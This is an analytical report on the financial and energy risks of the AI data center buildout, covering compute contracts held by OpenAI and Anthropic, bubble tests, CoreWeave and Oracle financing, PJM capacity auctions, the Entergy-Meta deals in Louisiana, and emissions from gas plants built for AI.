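AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for AI computing at their full value. Microsoft, the third-largest buyer, has signed for only $70.9 billion.

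| Signed contracts, November 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $730 billion | $672 billion |
| Non-cancelable | None known | $442 billion |
| Partly cancelable | $42 billion | $218 billion |
| Undisclosed or other terms | $688 billion | $12 billion |

Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses their computing, though it can end these contracts if the supplier seriously breaks them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has more freedom, because it has published no stock market filing and its suppliers' documents do not show whether it can cancel.

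Anthropic's own total is higher, at about $901 billion, including an estimated $451 billion for leases it had signed but that had not started by the end of September. Under American accounting rules, a lease goes on the balance sheet only when it begins, so these payments do not yet count as debt. Anthropic can end some of the leases, and others depend on the landlord getting permits or financing. The total is less than a fifth of the $5 trillion in Amodei's example, but far more than the company could pay if AI revenue stopped growing.

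OpenAI's largest contract is with Oracle. It is worth $300 billion over five years (Scott, 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*), an average of $60 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, according to a Financial Times report described in *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). OpenAI therefore needs fast growth, new investors or both just to pay Oracle. Parekh wrote in September that people expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public in 2026 and 2027.

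Investors had previously heard that OpenAI's revenue was about $70 billion, because some had adjusted the figure to match how Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners. On October 8, the day of the report, CoreWeave's shares fell as much as 8%, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%. Cape Fear Advisors says only that the falls followed the report. If the report did cause them, a correction to one customer's sales figure was enough to move its suppliers' share prices.

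Oracle announced on November 20 that it had all the money it needed to fulfill its OpenAI contract, after selling $20 billion of debt and shares (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Part of its financing comes from vendors, which typically means that suppliers let a customer pay later. Oracle expects positive free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, from December 2027, when the second half of its 2028 fiscal year begins. It is aiming for more than $30 billion in fiscal 2029. The funding allows Oracle to build the data centers, but it doesn't ensure that OpenAI can pay for them, and the 2029 target depends on those payments.

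CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to other companies, is more exposed. It had $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September, according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. In the third quarter it paid $846 million in interest, about 7% of that debt at a yearly rate, out of revenue of $3.66 billion. Its operating income was $207 million, a quarter of the interest. (Operating income is what remains after deducting depreciation, which uses no cash, so CoreWeave was not necessarily borrowing to pay interest.)

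Customer contracts make borrowing much cheaper for CoreWeave. It was arranging a loan backed by these contracts at 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on its unsecured bonds. It does not plan to sell more unsecured debt at that higher rate through 2027. Customers also pay in advance. Their advances came to $2.1 billion in the third quarter, more than CoreWeave's operating cash flow (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*), and the company expected about $9 billion more within three months. Relying on these advances works well while chips are scarce, but if AGI were late and AI companies wanted less computing, they would stop paying in advance just as CoreWeave's rents fell.

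CoreWeave has contracts for $132.5 billion of future revenue. But Arun points out that two customers, Microsoft and Nvidia, supplied more than 70% of its yearly revenue when he studied it in 2025, and Nvidia also makes the chips CoreWeave buys.

The hyperscalers can survive a much longer delay, though with less spare cash than before. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle were putting a record 60% of their operating cash flow into capital spending by June 2025, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025). Capital spending is now about half of revenue, so their operating cash flow must also be about half of revenue to avoid borrowing.

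### Bubbles, overinvestment and bad timing

A bubble is a price above what an asset's expected earnings justify. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) write the price as *P* = *F* + *B*, where *F* is today's value of those earnings and *B* is the extra that people pay because they expect to sell to someone else for more. Fermi, a nuclear power startup, may have had a large *B*. It was briefly worth more than $19 billion when it listed on the stock market in 2025, before it had developed any data centers, and its shares then fell below their listing price (Fortune, 2025).

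Overinvestment means building more capacity than customers will ever pay enough to justify. It can happen without a bubble if share prices are sensible but every company builds for the same customers. When a bubble does burst, shares can halve even though the data centers stay full and companies haven't overinvested.

A sound investment can lose money if its income starts late. Suppose a campus's buildings, cooling and grid connection cost $15 billion and would bring in $1.5 billion a year for 20 years. At 7% interest, that income is worth $15.9 billion today, slightly more than the cost. If the same income starts three years late, it is worth $13 billion, and the investment loses about $2 billion. An owner who paid cash can absorb that loss and wait, but one who borrowed the whole sum must pay $1.05 billion in interest each year before any income arrives. An owner who can't make those payments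 may lose the campus to the lender, who would then collect the 20 years of rent.

If AGI came five years late, most of the buildings and grid connections would have been built too early. The chips would be closer to overinvestment, because they would reach the end of their lives before AGI arrived.

Wang and Chen propose five kinds of evidence for telling a bubble from a sound boom. An analyst would measure how much of a company's business really depends on AI, estimate its value from its future earnings, test how its price has moved, measure hype and share sales, and check whether its capital spending can pay for itself. One of the price tests asks whether a price rises faster the higher it already is. In simplified form it estimates *β* in

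Δ*y* = *α* + *β* × *y*,

where *y* is the price and Δ*y* its next change. A *β* reliably above zero indicates explosive growth. The weakness of this test for AI is that a company whose earnings really were exploding would fail it too.

For capital spending, they say that yearly AI revenue should be at least

*C*/*L* + *O* + *rK*,

where *C* is the capital spending, *L* the equipment's useful life, *O* the running costs, *K* the money invested and *r* the cost of capital. For the $47 billion campus, spreading each part's cost over its own life gives about $7.1 billion a year, and electricity costs about $0.7 billion. At 7%, the return that investors require adds $3.3 billion, so the campus needs about $11 billion of revenue in its first year. At 14%, close to the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, it needs more than $14 billion. The same campus can therefore be a good investment for Microsoft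 and a bad one for a smaller company.

Wang and Chen reviewed existing evidence rather than running the tests themselves, and concluded that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. The leading chipmakers have the strongest support, since Nvidia sold $75.2 billion of data center products in one quarter. Wang and Chen see more risk in private AI laboratories with very high valuations, software companies that add little to someone else's model, and speculative data centers. Their judgment seems reasonable, but without test results nobody can say how much of any particular price is due to a bubble.

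Arun's report *Bubble or Nothing* (2025) examines who owes money to whom and warns about uncertain revenue, aging chips, growing debt and circular financing, in which companies invest in their own customers and count on the money coming back as sales. For example, a chipmaker might buy $10 billion of shares in an AI company that then spends the $10 billion on its chips. If the AI company's revenue comes late, the chipmaker loses sales and its shares in the AI company lose value. By summer 2026 Arun was less worried about a sudden collapse, because deals like Hyperion had given the largest companies more time, but he still considered smaller companies fragile.

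The property firm JLL says there is no bubble. *Data Centers Continue to Vacuum Up the Investment Dollars* (Commercial Observer, 2026) reports JLL's finding that tenants had already leased 73% of the 8 GW of American data centers under construction. JLL earns money from data center deals, but the figure is good evidence that the buildings won't stand empty in the near future. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a delay in AGI, because a lease only moves the risk from the landlord to the tenant. Some developers were also trying to borrow freely against future rents. Fortune reported that one asked for a loan of 150%, arguing that the finished data center would be worth more once rents began.

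*Yes: AI Is a Bubble* (DeLong, 2025) points out that share prices were near the records of the late 1990s, while long-term interest rates were low by historical standards. If investors broadly expected AI to make everyone much richer soon, rates should rise, because companies would compete to borrow for new projects and people would have less reason to save. Bond buyers in 2025 therefore do not seem to have been counting on transformative AI, even if buyers of technology shares were.

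### How far the losses could spread

AI companies and their suppliers owed $1.2 trillion by October 2025, more than American banks owed in the investment-grade bond market. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy report from Vanderbilt University, argues that a crash could look more like the 2008 financial crisis than the end of the dot-com boom, because the economy relies so heavily on AI investment and the financing is so opaque.

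Arun doubts this. In 2008, losses on home mortgages spread throughout the financial system through complex securities. The market for comparable data center securities is small and concentrated. The finance newsletter *minsky and the double tap* also expresses little concern about private credit for AI.

The case for a 2008-style banking crisis looks weak, because the companies with the most to lose include some of the world's most profitable. A recession is easier to imagine. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that AI-related investment added almost one percentage point to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025, or 39% of the total. If companies stopped increasing their spending, that contribution would disappear even if every loan were repaid. Wang and Chen also cite a 2026 International Monetary Fund note that sets out scenarios in which AI affects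 whole economies, with results that depend partly on how fast people adopt it and how stable the financial system is. The note does not test for a bubble.

### The dispute over a government backstop

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government might provide a "backstop" (a loan guarantee) for financing AI chips. Critics took this as a request for a bailout, and later that day she said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments.

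David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, answered that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because the country had at least five major AI developers and if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed guarantees only for American chip factories. Lehane's letter to the White House, written about ten days before the dispute, had also proposed loan guarantees to help manufacturers expand, not to pay for OpenAI's data centers. But the letter did ask for a tax credit that would cover AI data centers.

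A government guarantee can lead a company to build a project that has an expected loss. Suppose a company would gain $100 billion from a campus if AGI came on time and lose $60 billion if it came late, and it puts the chance of an on-time arrival at 30%. Its expected result is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60, a loss of $12 billion, so it should not build. If the government agreed to cover half the loss, the company's expected result would become a gain of $9 billion and it would build, although the country as a whole could still expect to lose $12 billion.

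Even without a formal promise, lenders who believe that the government would rescue a large borrower charge it less interest and ask fewer questions about when AGI will arrive. *minsky and the double tap* accepts that some rescues are necessary, but argues that governments should be open about using taxpayers' money because this openness gives them more power to regulate the industry afterwards.

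The government could also let a company fail and keep its data centers running under new owners, as happened with the fiber networks after 2001. That would protect customers and leave the losses with the shareholders and lenders who were paid to take the risk. But the government would struggle to promise this convincingly while also calling AI a race that the United States has to win. Lenders who hear both may well conclude that Washington would not let OpenAI or Oracle stop building.

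## Who pays for power plants and lines if the demand does not come

Unlike lenders and shareholders, electricity customers did not choose to bet on AI, but they share some of the risk because American utilities charge everyone they serve for new plants and lines. If a utility builds for a data center that never opens, its ratepayers (the households and businesses that pay its regulated prices) may have to pay for the equipment.

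### How a utility recovers the cost of a plant

In states such as Louisiana, one company owns the power plants and lines in its area and sells the electricity. Because it has no competitors, a state commission controls its prices. The utility forecasts demand and asks the commission for permission to build. Once the plant is running, its cost joins the rate base, the equipment on which the utility may earn a return. The commission then works out how much revenue the utility needs each year:

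*R* = *E* + *D* + *rB*,

where *E* is running costs such as fuel and wages, *D* is a year's depreciation, *B* is the part of the rate base that customers have not yet paid off, and *r* is the allowed return. The commission divides *R* among households, shops and factories, and sets prices that should bring in each group's share.

Suppose a utility sells 60 terawatt-hours a year and has fixed costs of $3 billion, or 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. It builds gas plants for $3 billion, spreads the cost over 30 years and earns a 7% return. In their first year, the plants add $100 million of depreciation and $210 million of return. If a new data center buys 15 terawatt-hours at the same price as everyone else, fixed costs fall to 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month pays almost $6 less. If the data center never opens, fixed costs rise to 5.5 cents and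 the household pays about $5 more.

A utility can be right that a data center will lower bills, provided the data center is built. But the utility earns a return on what it builds even if customers barely use it, so it has a reason to accept high forecasts of demand. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that this profit model makes it harder to weed out speculative projects. A commission can refuse to let a utility charge customers for a bad investment, but it usually does so only if the decision was unreasonable given what the utility knew at the time. Customers can therefore end up paying for an investment based on a reasonable forecast that turned out to be wrong.

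In the 1970s, American utilities ordered power plants for demand that did not come. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, and utilities planned for that to continue. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to between 2% and 3%. A utility that built for ten years of 7% growth and got 2.5% would have had about 54% more capacity than it needed. Utilities canceled more than 100 nuclear reactors, some of them half-built, and utility commissions spent the 1980s arguing over who should pay.

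The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, started five reactors and abandoned four, and the contracts determined who paid for them. A federal power agency had promised to cover the costs of two, so electricity customers across the Northwest paid for those for decades. The other two had no such backing. In 1983 the group defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for them, and the bondholders took most of the loss.

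### How PJM charges for demand that does not exist yet

PJM runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. In much of this region, independent companies own the power plants and bear the risk that the plants won't be needed. But customers also pay through a capacity market, in which PJM buys commitments from plant owners to have their plants available in a future year.

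PJM normally holds its capacity auction three years before the year it covers, though the gap has been shorter recently. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, explains that PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and accepts the cheapest offers that meet the total. The most expensive plant needed in an area sets the price that every accepted plant there receives. The companies that supply electricity to homes and businesses pay the bill and pass the cost on to them.

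Because of this single price, a small increase in forecast demand can raise the total cost a lot. Suppose the owners of 100 GW of plants would accept $100 per megawatt per day, and the owner of the next plant would require $180. If PJM adds 1 GW of expected data centers to its forecast, it pays all 101 GW the higher price. The daily cost rises from $10 million to $18.2 million, of which only $180,000 is for the extra gigawatt. The 2026/27 auction had a similar result. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by PJM's independent market monitor that large new loads raised the cost by 82.1% and the amount of capacity bought by only 0.7%.

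The monitor makes these estimates by working out each auction's result with and without data centers. The table combines its figures with prices and totals from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026):

| Year covered | Price per megawatt per day | Total | Due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (64%) |
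| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

Data centers account for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the $63.6 billion total cost of PJM's last four capacity auctions, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Since the 2026/27 auction, a price cap has limited how far extra demand can raise prices, so data centers' falling share of the cost does not mean that their influence is shrinking. PJM's market monitor estimates that the 2027/28 auction would have cost $9.9 billion more without the cap.

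Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the 2027/28 capacity cost came from data centers that did not exist when PJM held the auction in December 2025. That is about $93 for each person in the region, though businesses pay much of it. If those data centers open two years late, customers will still have paid for the capacity.

These totals overstate what customers pay at auction prices, because some suppliers own plants or have signed separate contracts. Capacity is also only one part of the cost of electricity. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) puts all PJM wholesale costs at $56.7 billion for the part of 2026 that the monitor had reviewed by August, so the data centers' 9% share was about $5 billion. Lahvis and colleagues blame high prices on data centers, but also on slow permits, scarce turbines and a connection process that took new gas projects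 an average of 7.4 years.

Each capacity market auction covers a single year, so if AGI is late and companies cancel data centers, PJM can lower its next forecast and the price may fall. But yearly prices have attracted few new plants. The latest auction brought in only 525 MW of new and expanded generation and left PJM 6.8 GW short of its target.

PJM therefore wants a separate "backstop" auction. In January 2026 the White House's energy council and the region's governors called for commitments of up to 15 years to new plants. PJM estimated for its latest auction that the simplest kind of new gas turbine would need at least $663 per megawatt per day. At that price, filling a 6.8 GW gap would cost about $1.7 billion a year, or $25 billion over 15 years. If neither data centers nor other customers needed the power, somebody would still be paying for the plants into the 2040s. Howland's *PJM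 files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026) reports PJM's view that the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from these costs.

The monitor would prefer to take data centers out of the ordinary auction. Data centers would contract for their own power plants, or PJM would buy capacity for them in separate auctions under 15-year contracts. In November 2026 the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). Taking data centers out of the auction has a clear advantage if AGI is late, because they, rather than households, would pay for the mistaken forecast.

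### Why demand forecasts overshoot

A developer who wants to build one 500 MW data center may ask five utilities for power and build wherever it can connect first. If all five count the request, their combined forecasts rise by 2,500 MW. Developers may also ask for more power than they expect to need at first, because they could wait years for an increase later. A utility that counts announcements as future demand will include projects that have no tenant or financing.

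Requests for power can shrink when a utility asks developers for money, as they did at AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility. It had stopped accepting new data centers because it could not handle the requests, which came from 50 customers and totaled 30 GW, according to Tomich (2026), in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. In July 2025 the state commission approved a large-load tariff, a set of special terms for very large customers. Developers then requested formal studies, which they had to pay for, of only 13,023 MW at 36 sites and signed contracts for 5,642 MW, as New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* reports. The contracts covered about 81% less power than the original requests.

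The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in court, told the Marietta Times that AEP Ohio never used the 30 GW figure for planning and has not reduced the forecast it gives PJM (*AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026). That figure therefore does not show that the utility's planning forecast was five times too high. AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12,219 MW before the tariff, which brings the total to almost 18 GW by 2035. Its customers' peak demand in recent years was 8 to 10.5 GW.

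Some of the developers who left may also have taken real projects to a state with easier terms. The case is good evidence that requests are a poor guide to demand, but much weaker evidence about signed contracts, on which the parent company, American Electric Power (AEP), bases much of its forecast. AEP (2025) told PJM that take-or-pay contracts backed 77% of its large projects through 2030 and that less binding agreements backed the rest.

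Forecasts for the near future can also be too low. Lahvis and colleagues note that in summer 2025, new large loads were 14% above forecast in the Chicago area and 12% above in Dominion's part of the grid, which includes northern Virginia. In three other areas, none of the expected load appeared. The errors partly canceled out across PJM, but that does not help a local utility that has built a line for load that did not appear.

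Lovins compares today's AI forecasts with a 1999 claim that information technology would need half the nation's electricity. That claim started from a mistaken estimate. In a report for a group the coal industry financed, Mark Mills calculated that the internet already used 8% of American electricity. He and Peter Huber then predicted in Forbes that coal would supply much of the growth in demand. Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the estimate one kind of equipment at a time. For example, Mills had allowed 1,000 watts for a personal computer and its accessories, when a typical computer and monitor used about 150. Koomey's group concluded that Mills's total was about eight times too high and that the internet used about 1% of the nation's electricity.

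Between 2000 and 2004, companies built roughly 200 GW of gas plants in the United States. The internet was only one of several reasons, and demand grew too slowly to use the plants fully. Many of the owners sold power in competitive markets without a guaranteed return, so their shareholders and lenders took much of the loss. Lahvis and colleagues report that turbine makers are expanding cautiously because they fear another round of overinvestment.

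Koomey's criticism applies only partly to AI. Mills was wrong about how much electricity computers were already using, whereas today's largest data centers have meters, and their use is growing quickly. But nobody can measure the part of 2030 demand that depends on better AI or on revenue that has not arrived.

### Meta's contract in Louisiana

Entergy Louisiana's plan to power Meta's Hyperion campus protects the utility's customers for a time but leaves them with some of the risk. In August 2025 the Louisiana Public Service Commission let Entergy build three gas plants for the campus, at a cost Fortune (2025) put at $3 billion. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, about half the life of a gas turbine, according to News From The States.

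If Entergy spreads the $3 billion evenly over 30 years, customers will still owe $1.5 billion when the contract ends. At a 7% return, they would also pay Entergy's investors $840 million over the next 15 years, for a total of about $2.3 billion, or an average of $156 million a year. For the example utility that sells 60 terawatt-hours, that would add about $2.60 to a household's monthly bill.

The calculation assumes that Meta leaves in year 16 and nobody else needs the plants. Biz Magazine reports that an Entergy representative told the commission that customers would instead inherit generators Meta had paid for, which he called a gift. He may be right if Louisiana needs the power in the 2040s, because the half-paid plants would be a bargain even with fewer years left to run. The three plants have about 2.3 GW of capacity, so the unpaid cost after 15 years would be about $650 per kilowatt,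 compared with $2,000 to $3,000 for a new gas plant today. If AI disappoints and the state has too much power, customers would be left paying for plants they don't need.

Logan Burke, who heads the consumer group Alliance for Affordable Energy, doubts that Entergy's shareholders would take the loss. She told News From The States that the commission had not historically forced Entergy to absorb such costs. An adviser to the commission said it was possible but not likely that customers would have to pay.

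In March 2026 Entergy and Meta announced a much larger deal, which adds seven gas plants with more than 5,200 MW of capacity, according to Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026). The deal lasts 20 years, according to WBRZ's *State regulators weigh in on Entergy, Meta deal* (2026). At $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt, the new plants would cost $10 billion to $16 billion. If that cost is spread over a 30-year plant life, a third of it would still be unpaid when the contract ended. Together, the two deals could leave $5 billion to $7 billion unpaid, not counting any return to investors.

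Entergy expects the agreements to save its other customers $2.65 billion, most of it over 20 years. The savings would come before the unpaid costs, so a commissioner who approves the deal today will probably have left office before anyone knows whether it was good. Phillip May, Entergy's chief executive in Louisiana, has written that Meta is paying for all 7.5 GW of gas plants "through its contract term". His statement is consistent with both the savings and costs remaining unpaid after the contract ends.

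Meta could also leave early. The contract has minimum bills, but a group of large industrial customers, including Dow and ExxonMobil, still told regulators that the campus would raise Entergy's load in the state by about 30% and expose existing customers to unprecedented financial risk, S&P Global reports. Entergy's customer is a Meta subsidiary called Laidley. After Meta brought in outside investors to finance the campus, opponents represented by Earthjustice, an environmental law group, asked the commission to investigate the new arrangement and whether Entergy had acted prudently. Their concern makes sense, because minimum bills protect other customers only if the company that owes them can pay.

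If the 15 years of payments start in 2028, they would run until 2043, well past an AGI arrival in the early 2030s but short of the Forecasting Research Institute's median dates of 2047 and 2050.

### Large-load tariffs and company pledges

AEP Ohio's tariff applies similar protections to every large new data center. According to AEP, the term is 12 years, including up to four years for the site to reach full use, and projects that fail or cancel must pay an exit fee. The largest customers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, so a data center that reserved 500 MW and used 200 MW would pay for 425 MW. Under the old terms, the minimum was 65%, or 325 MW, according to the law firm Vorys.

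The tariff also requires more collateral from customers without strong credit ratings and large cash reserves. This requirement falls most heavily on smaller AI companies and developers, which are also the most likely to fail if revenue comes late.

Microsoft, Google, Amazon, a Meta subsidiary and the manufacturers' energy group backed a different settlement, according to the Ohio commission (PUCO, 2025). The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, argues in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that their version would have moved more costs onto households. The manufacturers object that a utility should not single out one industry. But a data center can add as much demand as a city and then close, so a utility has good reason to ask it for more security than a small factory.

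In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases that their data centers cause. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need, to help bring new power plants online, and to cover its effect on prices where new supply is not ready. It will pay for the upgrades through its monthly electricity charges. If a site closed early, those payments could stop unless a contract required them to continue. These commitments cover data centers that partners develop for Anthropic. The company is still exploring what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centers.

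Neither the tariffs nor the pledges deal fully with the capacity market. AEP Ohio's tariff mainly protects customers from the cost of lines and substations, but they still pay higher PJM prices through their electricity supplier. Joseph Bowring, who heads the market monitor, told Utility Dive that companies cannot keep the White House pledge under PJM's current rules. When an expected data center raises the price for everyone, most of the extra money goes to existing power plants, and bills don't show how much of the increase each company caused. He thinks only a separate auction would make the data centers pay.

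Older contracts are another gap. About two-thirds of the 18 GW that AEP Ohio has under contract dates from before the tariff, and Vorys notes that the new terms exempt some earlier customers. Even a 12-year contract covers only part of the life of a transmission line, which lasts 30 years or more.

Household electricity bills can rise even when data centers pay their full cost of service. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites a Virginia state study that found data centers there were doing so. The study still estimated that serving future demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's generation and transmission costs, because new plants cost more than old ones and all customers share the expense. A delay in AGI could spare Virginians some of that increase if companies canceled their projects before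 the utility built for them. After construction, a delay would leave fewer customers to share the cost.

Ireland puts more of the risk on data centers. Marciniak reports that new ones must provide generation or storage equal to the most power they can draw from the grid. Ireland has reason to be strict, since data centers used 22% of its electricity in 2024.

### State limits after the 2026 elections

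Demand can also come late because voters object to data centers. After the November 2026 elections, the research firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data center capacity faced new political risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) expects pauses in some of the largest markets and new rules in many states, but does not expect the boom to end.

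The 191 GW is a total of planned projects, so it may include the same duplicate and speculative projects that inflate utility forecasts. It is three times the 62.2 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, SemiAnalysis, 2026) explains that elections can have little effect on projects due in 2027, because builders have already started about three-quarters of that capacity in the top 20 states. Builders have not started most of the 2028 capacity.

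They consider a long permit freeze in Texas the largest single risk to the American buildout. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to join the main Texas grid and halted new connections until the audit is finished. The grid operator's final report is due in mid-December. Capstone is less worried. In *This Year’s Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message*, it attributes the audit largely to election-year pressure and sees little danger beyond the delay for projects that answer the state's questions.

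For ratepayers, the timing of a pause matters more than its length. If Ohio stopped a data center in 2027 before anyone had built its substation, AEP Ohio could drop the project and PJM could remove the data center from its next forecast. But if Louisiana stopped one after Entergy had bought turbines to power it, Entergy would still ask its other customers to pay for whatever the data center's contract did not cover.

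## Gas plants built for AI and the emissions they commit

The plants that Entergy is building for Meta will burn natural gas, as will most of the plants that AI companies want beside their own data centers. Gas suits companies in a hurry because developers can build on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. It also supplies steady power day and night, and engineers have decades of experience with it. If AGI comes late, the rush will have been unnecessary, but the plants could keep emitting carbon dioxide (CO2) into the 2050s.

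### Why a deadline favors gas

Large data centers can wait as long as five to seven years for a grid connection (Pomerantz 2026, *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*). *Bypassing the Grid* (Thomas) estimates that an AI data center brings in $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. A power plant for an off-grid 1 GW site typically costs about $5 billion (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros 2026, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*), so a plant that lets the site open a year sooner can bring in twice what it cost.

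Fuel efficiency hardly matters by comparison. The most efficient gas plants, called combined-cycle plants, use a gas turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. If the owner of a 1 GW plant running at 80% of capacity chooses simpler machines that burn 30% more gas, the extra fuel costs about $50 million a year, assuming a gas price of $3.50 per million British thermal units. The data center earns that much revenue within two days.

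Efficient plants also take too long to get. GE Vernova, one of the three leading turbine makers, had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Developers have turned instead to piston engines, small turbines derived from jet engines, and refurbished machines. Most of the gas equipment they can get quickly is now the dirtier kind, so a company planning for 2028 instead of 2035 is likely to emit more CO2 per unit of electricity.

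Some politicians encourage this. Governor Abbott has urged developers in Texas to build their own plants to avoid straining the grid, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects*.

### Planned, ordered and built

In August 2026, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos 2026) counted 189 GW of American gas capacity meant to power data centers directly. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, was tracking 126 GW of on-site gas plants, and Thomas's company Cleanview had found about 90 GW of on-site power. All three totals are of proposed projects, many of which will fail.

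Equipment orders are better evidence. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site AI power, about 20 GW of them from the second quarter of 2026. Their count includes fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Even a binding order does not guarantee a plant, because some projects fail after buying their turbines. One buyer took over another company's delivery slot for 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included.

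Only about 2 GW of gas capacity built for AI was running in mid-2026. Estimates of how much is under construction range from about 1 GW (Thomas) to 16.9 GW (Martos). Martos includes dedicated plants that are not on the data center's side of the meter, while Thomas looks for building work in satellite images. Thomas expects about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027.

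Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, calculated that the 126 GW would emit 318 million tonnes of CO2 a year at 60% use. That implies 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour, a typical rate for the simpler turbines. The same assumptions give the following emissions for the other totals:

| Stage | Capacity | CO2 per year | Compared with all US power emissions in 2025 |
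|---|---|---|---|
| Running, mid-2026 | 2 GW | 5 million tonnes | 0.3% |
| Under construction (Martos) | 16.9 GW | 43 million tonnes | 3% |
| Equipment ordered (Holbrook and colleagues) | 75 GW | 189 million tonnes | 13% |
| Planned (BloombergNEF) | 126 GW | 318 million tonnes | 21% |
| Planned (Martos) | 189 GW | 477 million tonnes | 32% |

The last two rows are unlikely to happen in full. More than half of the data center projects in Martos's count have no named turbine or engine maker. Developers also postponed the start of roughly 45 GW of gas plants worldwide in the first half of 2026. Plans for new fossil fuel plants in the United States slowed in the second quarter, according to Rives and Dlin (2026). But most of the 75 GW already has a buyer who would lose money by canceling, so a large increase in emissions is likely unless AI companies cut their plans soon.

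### The off-grid campuses

| Site | Company | On-site capacity | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 and 2, near Memphis | xAI | 1.5 GW | Running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | OpenAI | Over 2.1 GW | About to start in September |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 0.57 GW | Under construction |
| GW Ranch, West Texas | Amazon | 7.65 GW | Land clearing in July |
| Kilby, West Texas | Microsoft and Chevron | 2.67 GW | Contract signed, no construction by late June |
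| Jupiter, New Mexico | OpenAI and Oracle | 2.45 GW | Delayed |

Amazon confirmed in August that it had acquired the GW Ranch site and would buy power from the plant (Thomas 2026, *Scoop*). The 7.65 GW figure is the combined maximum of the plant's 35 turbines, but it would normally deliver 5 GW. Its permit allows 33 million tons of CO2 a year, which is more than any single source in the country emits now and roughly what the turbines would emit if they all ran at full power all year. Delivering 5 GW would produce about 22 million tons a year.

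Amazon plans to switch the site to grid power when a connection becomes available. The plant's developer also proposes 750 MW of solar panels, which in West Texas would supply only about 4% of the 5 GW.

From a plant thirty miles away, Chevron plans to sell Microsoft power for 20 years, starting in 2028. Chevron (2026) expected to make its final investment decision by the end of the year. According to Day and Chediak, the two plants together could emit up to 45 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, slightly less than half of Washington state's emissions.

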